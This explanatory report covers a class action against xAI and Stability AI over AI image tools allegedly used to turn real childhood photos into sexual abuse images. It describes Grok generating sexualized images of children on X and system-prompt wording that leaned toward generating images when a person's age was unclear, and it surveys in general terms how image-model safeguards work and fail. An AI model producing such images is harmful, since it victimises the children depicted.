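# The class action against xAI and Stability AI over AI-generated child sexual abuse images

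## What the lawsuit is and the background needed to follow it

*Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp.* is a proposed class action in which five women and girls, identified as Jane Does 1 to 5, are suing two makers of AI image generators, xAI and Stability AI, over sexual images of them as children. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the chatbot Grok. Stability AI makes the image model Stable Diffusion. The plaintiffs allege that people in their circles (a friend, a stepfather, a classmate's relative) took ordinary photos of them as minors and used Grok, or an app built on Stability AI's models, to turn those photos into sexual images. No court has found these allegations true. The case is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a federal trial court, as No. 5:26-cv-02246.

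Three teenagers from Tennessee began the case against xAI alone in March 2026. In July 2026, two law firms, Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein and Baehr-Jones Law, filed the current, amended complaint. It added two plaintiffs, one in Wyoming and one in Wisconsin, and made Stability AI a defendant, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), a report by NPR.

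The plaintiffs are seeking damages, punitive damages (an extra sum meant to punish) and injunctive relief, according to Lieff Cabraser's announcement of the filing. Injunctive relief is a court order to do something or stop doing it, which here would mean stronger safeguards against abusive images. Some of the claims rest on two federal laws. Masha's Law lets victims of listed child-exploitation crimes sue for damages, and the Trafficking Victims Protection Act allows suits against those who knowingly profit from a trafficking venture. The rest are state-law claims such as negligence, defective design and public nuisance (harm to the public at large).

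Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority for it is "categorically wrong", and that it has "implemented robust safeguards". xAI did not answer NPR's request for comment, but a statement from the safety team of X, Musk's social media platform, shows xAI's position. The team posted it in November 2026, on the day Virginia and Oregon brought their own suits over Grok. According to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026), the team blamed users for "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and for working to get around the safeguards.

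CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material, which US statutes still call "child pornography". A morphed image is a real photo of an identifiable child that someone has altered to show the child in sexual conduct. The plaintiffs say every image of them in this case is a morphed image, which separates the case from disputes over wholly synthetic pictures of children who do not exist. It also means that the starting photos were lawful. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the March filing, relies on this point to argue that the uploaded pictures became illegal only once Grok had altered them on xAI's servers.

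### Complaints, classes and motions to dismiss

A civil case opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out what they believe happened and which laws they think the defendant broke. Their lawyers normally write it before they can compel the other side to hand over records. That matters here because much of the evidence about how Grok handled a given request would be in xAI's logs. Lawyers mark less certain points with the phrase "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe something without first-hand knowledge. In March, the plaintiffs' lawyers used the phrase for the allegation that the app on the Tennessee suspect's phone had licensed or bought its access to Grok.

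An amended complaint replaces the earlier one, so a pending motion against the old version usually becomes moot. In May 2026, Judge R. Brooke Jackson (2026) declared a motion to dismiss moot in an unrelated federal case because the plaintiff had since filed a new complaint. The amended complaint in the xAI case also changed a central allegation. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in March that the Tennessee app relied on Grok, but in July they wrote that it relied on Stability AI's tools. News stories from the spring therefore describe an account of the Tennessee images that the plaintiffs have since revised.

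A class action allows a few people to sue on behalf of many others with the same grievance. Until a judge certifies the class, it is only proposed, and the court has only the five named plaintiffs' claims before it. To certify it, the judge must find, among other things, that the group is too large for its members to join the case one by one, that they share important questions of fact or law, and that the named plaintiffs' claims are typical of the rest. The lawyers have proposed two nationwide classes, one against each company, along with Tennessee subclasses. The classes would cover anyone in the United States whose real images as a minor were turned into sexually explicit content by Grok or by an app built on Stability AI's models. In March, when xAI was the only defendant, the lawyers said the class included "at least thousands of minors".

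Defendants usually file an early motion to dismiss, arguing that the law would give the plaintiffs no remedy even if every alleged fact were true. The judge assumes for the moment that the factual allegations are true, but not the lawyers' legal conclusions, and decides whether those facts support a plausible claim. The ruling does not establish whether the allegations are actually true. If the claim is plausible, the case moves on to discovery, in which each side must give the other its relevant documents.

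xAI knows the procedure from the other side. It sued OpenAI in the same court for stealing trade secrets, and Judge Rita F. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. xAI filed an amended complaint in March, OpenAI moved to dismiss again, and Lin threw the case out a second time with no further chance to amend, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* recounted. Her reason was that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. The dispute never reached a trial. The Jane Does face the same risk on any claim where the alleged facts, however grim, do not match what the statute requires.

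### The two companies

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The first version of Grok, announced in November 2023, handled only text. Image generation was added in 2024. Most of the allegations against xAI concern Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. The plaintiffs date its release to July 28, 2025.

xAI has changed its name twice since the case began. It became SpaceXAI on July 6, 2026, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), the month the plaintiffs filed the amended complaint. Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026) that Musk said in October the name would change again, after President Trump called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence". The company is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. xAI remains the clearest name for it in this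 case because the original defendants were X.AI Corp. and its subsidiary X.AI LLC.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, in August 2022. Several versions followed, and the differences between their safeguards are central to the case against the company. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that Stability AI trained early versions on a dataset known to contain child sexual abuse material, tightened its safeguards in a later version, and then loosened them because users disliked the result.

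### How an image generator works

Stable Diffusion takes its name from diffusion, a technique many image generators use. To train such a model, developers collect a very large number of captioned pictures and add random noise, which looks like television static, to each one. A neural network then estimates the noise they added. After each wrong estimate, the training software slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. After enough rounds, the network can take a noisy picture and a caption and estimate what a cleaner version would look like.

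To make a new picture, the software starts with pure static. The network estimates the noise in it, as in training but with the user's prompt in place of the caption, and the software removes part of that noise. It repeats this step, often dozens of times, until a sharp image remains. If the user has uploaded a photo, the software can start from that photo under a partial layer of noise, or feed the photo to the network as a guide alongside the prompt. Enough of the original then remains for the person to be recognisable while other things in the picture change. Because each run can start from different static, one photo can yield many different results. This helps explain how a single user could produce about 7,000 images and videos from one photo, as the plaintiffs allege in the case of Jane Doe 4.

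In March, the lawyers used this mechanism to argue that the image is "in a technical sense, the model's own creation", because the model carries out every step and the user controls none of them after entering the prompt. If a judge accepts that, it becomes easier to treat xAI as the producer of the image. The description of the steps is fair, but it leaves out most of what the user does, which is to choose the child, upload the photo and ask for the result. The companies have every reason to argue that these actions make the user responsible.

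Other technical statements in the March complaint are less precise. The lawyers described a neural network "storing billions of files", but a trained model consists of parameters, not stored pictures, although some models can closely reproduce certain training images. It is also unclear whether Grok uses diffusion. xAI called the image model it introduced in December 2024 "autoregressive", which means the software builds a picture piece by piece and predicts each piece from the ones before it. The difference probably matters little to the case, because with either technique the software computes a new image from the user's prompt and photo.

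### Hosted and open-weight models

Where that computation happens matters much more. A hosted model runs on its maker's servers, and the plaintiffs allege that Grok's image tools work this way. The user's request and any photo go to xAI's servers, which send back the finished image. xAI can therefore refuse the request, check the image before sending it, keep a record and close the account. It can also change the product for everyone at once, or switch it off. In mid-January 2026 xAI said it had restricted image editing in Grok. But in February Reuters found, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that Grok was still generating sexualized images of people, even when users warned that the subjects had not consented.

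People can use a hosted model through another company's app. That company pays the model's maker for access and passes its customers' requests along. The maker still receives each request, but it may know only which app sent it, not which person made it. The plaintiffs alleged in March that xAI sells access in this way, and that every Grok image comes from xAI's servers even when the user is on another company's app. They also said that xAI had not made the Grok model publicly available. That is too broad as a claim about all of Grok, because xAI published the parameters of two text models, Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in 2025. Those releases did not include the image generator, which is the relevant model here.

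The maker of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer or a rented server. Michigan Public explained that the maker generally does not see what users ask for, and that users can remove its restrictions much more easily than with a closed model. Stability AI can release a safer version or stop offering an old one, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. It has influence mostly before release, when it decides which pictures to train on, which safeguards to build in, and whether to publish the weights. In the amended complaint, quoted in CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the lawyers argue that Stability AI knew people would foreseeably use its models to make CSAM "unless appropriate model-level safeguards were implemented".

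The plaintiffs have to argue a different case against each company. Their theory is that xAI itself produced and distributed CSAM from its servers, and they can point to what allegedly passed through those servers and what xAI's staff did or failed to do about it. That theory is harder to apply to Stability AI, whose servers may never have held the images. Against Stability AI, they have to connect its choices about training and release to an image that a user later made through another developer's app, and the company can contest each step.

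A person looking at a phone app often cannot tell which kind of model it uses. This may partly explain why the plaintiffs' account of the Tennessee app changed between March and July.

### From the Tennessee arrest to the amended complaint

The dates and events below up to March come mainly from Lieff Cabraser's March complaint, and the events are allegations. The January entry refers to a separate lawsuit with a similar name, which Watwe described in *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

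- Late December 2025: local police arrest a suspect in the Tennessee case and search his phone. Jane Doe 1 had seen altered images of herself on December 6 and had begun alerting other girls and their families.
- January 23, 2026: a different plaintiff files *Doe v. X.AI Corp.*, No. 5:26-cv-00772, in the same court. She seeks to represent everyone whom Grok depicted in a sexualized image without consent.
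- About February 12, 2026: Jane Does 2 and 3 learn through the criminal investigation that the suspect had altered photos of them too.
- February 2026: xAI sends a report about images of Jane Doe 4 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives companies' reports of CSAM. The plaintiffs call the report badly incomplete.
- March 16, 2026: Jane Does 1, 2 and 3 sue xAI.
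- July 2026: Jane Does 4 and 5 join the case, and Stability AI becomes a defendant.

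## What the five plaintiffs allege and what the July amendment changed

The plaintiffs are suing only the companies, not the three people who allegedly made the images. Each plaintiff therefore has to show which company's model altered her photos, as well as what happened to her. The evidence linking a model to the photos varies a good deal among the five, and in July the lawyers changed their claim about which company's model was used on the three Tennessee plaintiffs' photos.

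### The Tennessee images

Around December 6, 2025, an anonymous Instagram user wrote to Jane Doe 1. The sender told her that someone she knew had generated "pics" of her and uploaded them to the chat platform Discord, in a folder that also held files of other girls. The sender warned her after seeing how explicit the files were, and eventually sent her some of them. Lieff Cabraser gave this account in the March complaint, the source of most of the Tennessee details here.

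Jane Doe 1 recognised the settings and the original photos. One was from her school's homecoming in September 2025, another was her yearbook picture, and a video appeared to start from a family photo taken in August 2024. She later learned from the criminal investigation that another image had been made from a hiking photo. She could not tell by looking that the files were fake; she knew only because she had never done what they showed. She also knew that she had been a minor in three of the original photos, which matters because membership in the proposed class depends on a person's age in the original. The lawyers were inconsistent about the files they regard as CSAM, referring to four images in one paragraph and to three images and a video two paragraphs later.

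The suspect was a friend who, the lawyers allege, used her trust to get her to send him photos. The anonymous sender gave Jane Doe 1 a link to a Discord server with images and videos of at least 18 other girls, many of whom she knew from school. The suspect seemed to have made these files from pictures on social media. The files apparently came with the girls' real first names and the name of their school.

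Jane Doe 1 began warning the others and their families, someone contacted the police, and officers arrested the suspect later that month. According to the criminal investigator, he had also uploaded her images to Telegram, a messaging app, and Mega, a file-sharing service. In Telegram groups with hundreds of members, he allegedly traded them for sexual material showing other minors. This trade matters to the trafficking claim, which depends on an exchange of something of value.

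Jane Does 2 and 3 learned of the altered images from the police on or about February 12, 2026, about two months after the first message. Officers told Jane Doe 2 and her mother that the suspect had altered at least two photos of her, one taken at a beach. She found a matching set on her Instagram account from October 12, 2025. Officers told Jane Doe 3 and her mother about one altered image on the suspect's phone, but the lawyers did not identify the original photo or its date. The March accounts of both plaintiffs rest on what investigators told their families, while Jane Doe 1 can describe files she saw herself.

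### Jane Doe 4 and Jane Doe 5

Jane Doe 4 is a woman in her 20s from Wyoming. Her stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one ordinary photo taken at home when she was about 11, and traded them online. Michigan Public reported that police searched his devices and charged him with child exploitation offences; CyberScoop reported that they arrested and charged him. According to both reports, which draw on the amended complaint, he died by suicide two days later. Because he will not face a criminal trial, the civil case may be the only one in which a court examines how he made the images.

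The lawyers allege "on information and belief" that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models, according to the passage quoted in *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's xAI* (Datta, 2026). Annika Martin, a lawyer for all five plaintiffs, told NPR that the police had given this explanation to Jane Doe 4. xAI can fairly question it, because it is a secondhand account of the motives of a man who is now dead. The allegation that he used Grok at all is better supported. According to the plaintiffs, xAI itself sent NCMEC a report about Jane Doe 4's photo in February. If it did, the photo had reached xAI's systems.

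The Washington Post later told her story in *Her childhood photo. Thousands of explicit images. One woman's nightmare.*, published on August 15, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1643* (2026). The article opens with her arriving at her parents' house to set up a family party and finding the street full of police. The database's editors chose not to give a more exact chronology because it could help identify her.

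Some later coverage described Jane Doe 4 incorrectly. Engadget's *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM* (2026) called her a fourth party to the suit who "joins three other teenagers". She is not a teenager, and she joined in July together with Jane Doe 5, bringing the number of plaintiffs to five. The headline of OECD's *Grok AI Used to Generate Explicit Images of Minor* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, could also mislead readers about her age, because she was a child in the photo but already an adult when xAI released Grok Imagine.

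Jane Doe 4's current age does not by itself defeat her claim. The federal definition of an "identifiable minor", which the lawyers quoted in March, covers a recognisable person who was a minor when the image was made or "whose image as a minor was used" to make it. She relies on the second part of that definition.

Jane Doe 5, the plaintiff from Wisconsin, was 14 in a photo from her eighth-grade graduation. An adult male relative of a classmate allegedly turned the photo into CSAM with Grok and shared the results with others online. CyberScoop reported that police arrested and charged him, but that much of the material is still on the internet. Her account has the least public detail of the five. Neither Lieff Cabraser, in announcing the amended complaint, nor CyberScoop gave the number of images or explained how anyone had identified Grok as the tool. If xAI disputes the connection, the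 plaintiffs will need evidence such as records from the man's phone or xAI's logs.

In her statement with the announcement, Jane Doe 4 said that a predator does not need a picture from the internet, because any photo of a child will do. In her own case, stricter privacy settings would not have stopped a stepfather with a family photo, though they might have protected some of the girls on the Discord server. This is partly why the plaintiffs want the companies to build safeguards into the models.

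### The harm the plaintiffs say will last

The plaintiffs' lawyers describe harm that continued after the police stepped in. Jane Doe 1 has nightmares, struggles to eat and sleep, and has had to ask her school for academic support. Jane Doe 2 sought medical help because she could not sleep. She dreaded her graduation, feared retaliation for taking part in the criminal investigation, and worried that college admissions officers would find the images and think they were real. Jane Doe 3 fears that someone will see the image and recognise her face. Jane Doe 4 had to deal with what her stepfather had done while helping her mother cope with his death, and the lawyers say she has suffered from depression and suicidal thoughts. Jane Doe 5's mother said her daughter is very anxious about who has seen the images.

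Police told the three Tennessee plaintiffs that digital identifiers for their files are now in a national database that NCMEC manages. Such an identifier is normally a short code that software computes from a file, which lets investigators who later find a copy match it to the entry. According to the March complaint, NCMEC will notify the plaintiffs each time investigators identify one of their files in a criminal case. The lawyers expect the plaintiffs to receive these notices periodically for the rest of their lives, each time because another defendant had the images.

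The notices can only reflect what the police find, so the plaintiffs could learn very little from a long period without one. The lawyers call the prospect of undetected trading perhaps even more distressing. They did not discuss another limit, which is that the database's code for one file will not reliably match a new image generated from the same photo. Jane Doe 1 worries that the suspect may still be making more of these images.

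The girls in Tennessee have particular reason to fear being recognized. The names on the Discord server could lead a stranger to them, which the lawyers cite as a stalking risk. The plaintiffs also do not know who sent the Instagram warning. If it was a classmate, other students may also have the files.

The lawyers describe several plaintiffs' distress in almost the same words. They write that Jane Does 1, 2 and 5 each feel "a complete lack of control" over the spread of the files, and that Jane Doe 3 feels "a profound loss of control". Lawyers in a class action have a reason to use similar wording because they must show that the named plaintiffs' claims resemble those of the rest of the class. The companies can reply that the distress was individual, and that much of it came from what the perpetrators did with the images afterwards.

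### From Grok to Stability AI

The main differences between the two complaints are these:

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | Jane Does 1 to 3 | Jane Does 1 to 5 |
| Defendants | xAI | xAI and Stability AI |
| Model behind the Tennessee app | Grok | Stability AI's image tools |
| Model used on photos of Does 4 and 5 | Not yet in the case | Grok |
| Proposed classes | One nationwide class | Two nationwide classes, plus Tennessee subclasses |

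The March allegation about the Tennessee app began with police officers, who told Jane Doe 2's mother that the suspect had accessed xAI's technology through an app on his phone. The Spokesman-Review's *Teens allege Musk’s Grok chatbot made sexual images of them as minors*, a reprint of a Washington Post story, also credited the police with identifying Grok. The lawyers, who never named the app, then stated as fact that it relied on Grok and concluded that xAI's servers had produced the images.

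One piece of their evidence was weak even then. To show that xAI sells its image tools to other companies, they cited its announcement of the Grok Imagine API, which lets other developers' software send requests to Grok. But xAI made that announcement on January 28, 2026, about a month after police arrested the suspect. xAI may well have sold access earlier, but the announcement does not show that it did, or that this app was a customer.

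In July the lawyers wrote that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". Michigan Public, which quoted the sentence, did not explain why their account had changed. They may have identified the app and looked into how it worked, or the police may have corrected their first report. The app may also have used more than one company's model, as some image apps do, in which case both accounts could be partly true. Federal procedure generally lets plaintiffs revise their factual allegations, and even contradict earlier ones, as long as they act in good faith, so the change alone should not defeat the case. But it gives both companies an obvious reason to ask how the plaintiffs know which model was involved.

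The change also affects how early the images could have been made. In March the lawyers said the images of Jane Does 1 and 3 could not have been made before July 28, 2025, the date they gave for Grok Imagine's release. That limit doesn't apply to images made with Stability AI's tools, because people had been able to download Stable Diffusion since August 2022. Based on the original photos, the homecoming image still cannot be older than September 20, 2025, and the beach image of Jane Doe 2 probably cannot be older than October 12. But the video of Jane Doe 1 could date from any time after August 3, 2024, and the March complaint gives no other earliest date for Jane Doe 3's image. The dates matter to the claims against Stability AI because they help show which version of its models the app could have used.

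The amendment alleged a more direct connection between xAI and some of the images. In March the lawyers had to argue that xAI was responsible for what a customer of an unnamed company did, and they called the app a "cut-out" that xAI used to shield itself from liability. In July they alleged that the images of Jane Does 4 and 5 came through xAI's own Grok app, so xAI cannot blame an intermediary for those images.

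In March, the lawyers had accused xAI only in general terms of failing to report suspected crimes to NCMEC. Jane Doe 4's case also allowed them to cite a specific report and the information they say was missing from it.

Some news coverage still repeated the earlier account of the Tennessee images after it had changed. In August, Engadget and Datta described the three teenagers as alleging that Grok had altered their photos, more than a month after the lawyers had linked the app to Stability AI.

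### The proposed classes

In March, the suit defined a single class of everyone in the United States whose real images as minors xAI or Grok had altered into "sexualized images or videos", and whose face or other features were reasonably identifiable. Lieff Cabraser (2026) described the class in similar terms when announcing the suit. This definition excluded people whose photos had gone through an app built on Stable Diffusion, including, on the facts alleged in July, the three girls who started the case.

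The separate Stability AI class proposed in July covers those three. A person could belong to both classes if someone had run her childhood photos through both Grok and an app built on Stability AI's models. For both classes, the relevant age is her age in the original photo. Fortune (2026) described the March class as people who are minors or who were minors when someone created the explicit images, which would have excluded an adult like Jane Doe 4. The definition in the complaint did not exclude such adults.

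The definition may also have become narrower. Lieff Cabraser's July announcement refers to "sexually explicit content", not "sexualized" images. If the amended complaint uses the same wording, it could exclude many people. In the winter of 2025–26, users had Grok edit large numbers of photos to put women and children in bikinis. Such pictures are arguably sexualized but may not be sexually explicit. The narrower phrase fits the federal child-pornography claims better, because those statutes require a depiction of sexually explicit conduct.

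Each nationwide class has a corresponding Tennessee subclass, a smaller group within it that shares some legal or factual issue. Lawyers often propose subclasses when they want to rely on a particular state's law, and these probably exist so that people in Tennessee can bring claims under Tennessee law. Lieff Cabraser's change in wording hints at this. In March, it listed California law as the source of the state claims, but in July it referred only to "state law". One difficulty for a judge deciding whether to certify any of these groups is that a victim may not know which model an app used.

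### Whether the Tennessee plaintiffs still sue xAI

It is unclear whether Jane Does 1, 2 and 3, the Tennessee plaintiffs, still have claims against xAI. Michigan Public reported that the lawyers added Stability AI in connection with these three plaintiffs' claims, and Lieff Cabraser's announcement named Grok as the tool only for Jane Does 4 and 5. Both facts suggest that the Tennessee plaintiffs are suing Stability AI while the two new plaintiffs are suing xAI.

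The subclasses, however, suggest that at least one of the original three plaintiffs has a claim against xAI. A named plaintiff normally has to belong to the group she represents, and Jane Does 4 and 5 come from Wyoming and Wisconsin. If there is a Tennessee subclass against xAI, its representative would most likely be one of the original three, and she would need some basis for saying that Grok had altered her photo. An app that used both companies' models could provide that basis. Michigan Public also wrote that all five plaintiffs accuse "the companies" of producing CSAM, though that may be a reporter's shorthand. The case name, *Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp.*, isn't evidence either way because it carries over from March.

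If the Tennessee plaintiffs have dropped their claims against xAI, the company faces two named plaintiffs, and their lawyers no longer have to prove that xAI supplied the Tennessee app. If they have not, xAI can use the plaintiffs' July allegation about Stability AI's tools to argue that it had nothing to do with the Tennessee images.

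## How Grok made the images and which safeguards it allegedly lacked

According to the July account, Grok altered the photos of Jane Does 4 and 5 on xAI's own servers. That gave xAI chances to stop each image when it chose the training data, when it tested the model, when it received the photo and prompt, and before it sent the finished picture. In the March complaint, Lieff Cabraser alleged that xAI "did not use any of the industry standard methods" of keeping out sexual and abusive content. That is probably too broad, because the same complaint mentions a standing instruction to Grok not to create CSAM, and the plaintiffs say xAI reported Jane Doe 4's photo to NCMEC, so it did some checking. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that xAI had few safeguards, that they worked badly, and that xAI advertised how permissive the product was.

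### Where a maker can stop an image

The earliest safeguard is the choice of training data. Developers can use software to remove sexual images, pictures of children, or both. A model trained on few nude pictures will usually be bad at making them. But filtering software makes mistakes, and an error rate of a few percent leaves millions behind in a dataset of billions of pictures. The lawyers offer little evidence about xAI's filtering. They quote its December 2024 statement that it trained an image model on "billions of examples from the internet", which doesn't show how heavily xAI filtered the data, if at all.

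Before releasing a model, a company can pay outside experts to try to make it produce forbidden content, and then fix the weaknesses they find. Developers call this red teaming. The testers will miss some weaknesses that users later find. Testing for CSAM is harder still because testers generally cannot lawfully generate it, so they have to use a harmless stand-in and hope the result also holds for CSAM.

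Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. People rate its responses, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters so that it produces more responses like the ones they preferred. This happens during training, although the lawyers described it as happening while the model is in use. It makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

A prompt filter can reject bluntly worded requests, but one that reads only text doesn't examine the uploaded photo, which is where the child appears in this case. A maker can add software that estimates the age of the person in the photo. These estimates are more useful for young children than for people close to 18, whose age even humans can't reliably judge by looking. The photo of Jane Doe 4 at about 11 should have been one of the easier cases. A maker can also avoid having to estimate age by making the system refuse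 to sexualize any uploaded photo of a real person.

The maker can also attach its own written instructions, known as a system prompt, to every request. The lawyers wrote that these instructions "override any user prompts". Developers train models to prioritize them, but a model can still fail to follow them. Their main advantage is that a company can rewrite them in an afternoon without retraining the model.

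After the model makes a picture, a classifier (software that sorts images into categories) can score it before the user sees it. This catches forbidden images however the user worded the request. The company has to choose a threshold for blocking images. A strict threshold blocks lawful pictures of adults who look young, while a loose one lets abusive images through. A product that forbids nudity only has to detect it, but one that allows adult nudity also has to judge whether the person in each nude image looks like an adult, and an image of a child mistaken for an adult may be CSAM. This seems to me the best practical argument for the ban on all sexual images that the plaintiffs want.

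Matching images against known CSAM would have done little to protect the five plaintiffs, because it finds copies of files that investigators or companies have already listed. The original photos were ordinary family and school pictures, and the altered images were new, so neither would have been on a list. The lawyers overstated what the technique does when they wrote that it can block "similar, newly generated content".

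The maker of a hosted service can also watch an account over time. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) measures how secure a model is by how many requests someone needs before one succeeds. If a single request succeeds with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent requests succeeds is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. With *r* at 1%, a hundred requests give a chance of about 63%. Safeguards that rarely fail on a single request are therefore not enough if the company lets the same person keep trying.

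A classifier that caught only one abusive image in ten would, on average, have flagged about 700 of the roughly 7,000 images that the stepfather allegedly made. The plaintiffs allege that xAI sent NCMEC a single report. If both figures are right, xAI either had no effective classifier on those images or did very little with the alerts. A less damning possibility is that the software missed nearly all the images for the same reason, since they came from one photo. xAI's logs should show which explanation is correct.

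### Grok Imagine and spicy mode

The March complaint dates Grok Imagine's release to July 28, 2025. Berger Montague's complaint in the separate January class action gives August 4, the day Musk announced that all X Premium subscribers could use it. A staged release would explain the difference. In a July post, since deleted, an xAI employee advertised that the product's "spicy" mode "can do nudity". Lieff Cabraser cited an October 20 press release as the mode's official announcement, but people were using it more than two months earlier.

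Reporting from those first days supports the plaintiffs only in part. PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) described a generator whose lack of many guardrails was celebrated. It also reported that there were some extra restrictions on pictures of real people and that users had found it slightly tricky to get nudity in videos. So some filters existed, but they were not reliable. According to Berger Montague, a reporter who asked for pictures of a famous singer in August 2025, without asking for nudity, received topless videos.

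The evidence about xAI's attitude is stronger than the evidence about its engineering. Berger Montague quoted a senior employee who wrote on July 24, 2025, days before the launch, that xAI "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for its safety team. On August 11, Musk defended spicy mode by comparing it to the contest between the VHS and Betamax videotape formats. The plaintiffs' lawyers take this as a reference to the wider choice of pornography on VHS. If they are right, xAI deliberately offered sexual content for commercial reasons. That would not show that it wanted Grok to produce CSAM, since pornography made by and for adults is a separate and generally lawful market.

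Business Insider reported in September 2025, about three months before large numbers of altered pictures appeared on X, that some xAI workers had come across sexual content that included AI-generated CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told the outlet that a company without a hard line would face "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

### The instructions xAI published

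xAI publishes many of Grok's system prompts, so the plaintiffs can quote them without waiting for discovery. The version it posted on November 6, 2025 directed Grok to assume good intent, adding that "'teenage' or 'girl' does not necessarily imply underage". It also told Grok not to enforce additional content policies, and that there were no restrictions on fictional adult content with dark or violent themes. Berger Montague quoted another version, under which Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless xAI specified some elsewhere.

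The sentence about teenagers is accurate, since people call adult women girls and someone of 18 or 19 is a teenager. But it is a strange instruction to give an image generator, because it favours making the picture when the person's age is in doubt. A more careful company would have told the model to refuse sexual requests in those cases.

xAI has two good answers. One is that its published safety instructions also forbid "creating or distributing child sexual abuse material, including any fictional depictions", as both sets of lawyers concede. The other concerns which product the wording governed. The file's name ties it to the Grok 4 chat model, and the March complaint does not establish that requests typed directly into Grok Imagine passed through the same instructions. Even if they did, the sentence is about words in a prompt. The alleged abuse of Jane Does 4 and 5 began with photos,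 and a rule about how to read "girl" would not have mattered much if xAI had checked whether the photo showed a child.

### Grok inside other companies' apps

In March, the lawyers also relied on xAI's sales to other developers. They named HeyGen, Fal, ComfyUI, Invideo and Flora as customers for the Grok Imagine API and called them all platforms "built off Grok". That is wrong for at least ComfyUI, which began as an interface for running Stable Diffusion and works with many models. The lawyers did not accuse any of the five of producing the plaintiffs' images.

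Licensing the model to other apps affects which safeguards reach users. A warning or age check in Grok's own app doesn't reach someone using the model through a different app, while a classifier on xAI's servers covers everyone.

### The altered images on X, December 2025 and January 2026

Grok also has a public account on X. Users can tag it under someone else's photo and ask for a change, and the account posts the result as a public reply. According to Berger Montague, this feature opened to all users on December 24, 2025. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, in their New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

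Many users were asking Grok to undress women, and some were asking it to undress children. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that about 95% of the posts that tagged Grok were replies, nearly always under another person's post. In some of the examples, teenagers, mostly girls, had posted pictures of themselves, and strangers in the comments asked for sexualized versions. AI Forensics stressed in a later brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), that users got these images with simple, direct requests and did not have to defeat any safeguard.

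The episode matters to the plaintiffs' case mainly as evidence of what xAI knew, since none of the five alleges that her images came from these public replies. According to the March complaint, a member of xAI's technical staff replied on January 1 to a user who had pointed out that Grok was putting children in bikinis. The next day Musk answered posts about the trend with "Poor Grok" and a laughing emoji.

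The lawyers also rely on posts from Grok's account. One from late December acknowledged an altered image of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16. Another, quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), said that "we" were urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards". I would not put much weight on these posts, because the account normally publishes whatever the chatbot generates in reply to a user, and chatbots readily produce apologies. xAI can argue that no employee wrote or approved the posts.

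### How many images, and how anyone knows

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images on X between December 29 and January 8, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The press repeated this figure more than any other. It came from a sample of 20,000 images, not 200,000 as the March complaint states. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reprinted the Center's table, which shows 12,995 sexualized images in the sample of 20,000, including 101 of likely children. The Center scaled those shares up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted.

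The slip makes the estimate look more precise than it is. With 101 images in the sample, the total for children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone. A sample ten times larger would have cut that uncertainty to about a third. The 3 million figure has almost no sampling error because it is based on thousands of images.

According to Conger and colleagues, the Center counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A picture of a child in a bikini meets that definition but may not be CSAM under federal law. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reported that the Center had not looked at the original photos or the prompts. The Center therefore could not tell how many images were edits of real people,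 whether the originals were already sexualized, or who had consented. So the 23,000 figure is not an estimate of the number of CSAM images or of real children depicted.

Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud labeled 20,000 images with Google's Gemini model, which classified 2% of them as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud went through that subset by hand and identified 30 pictures of young women and girls in minimal clothing.

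| | Images examined | Period | Share sexualized or in minimal clothing | Sexualized images of apparent children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Dec 29 – Jan 8 | 65% | 101 (0.5%) |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Jan 1 – 7 | At least 41%, women only | No separate count |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | Dec 25 – Jan 1 | 53% | 30 (0.15%) |

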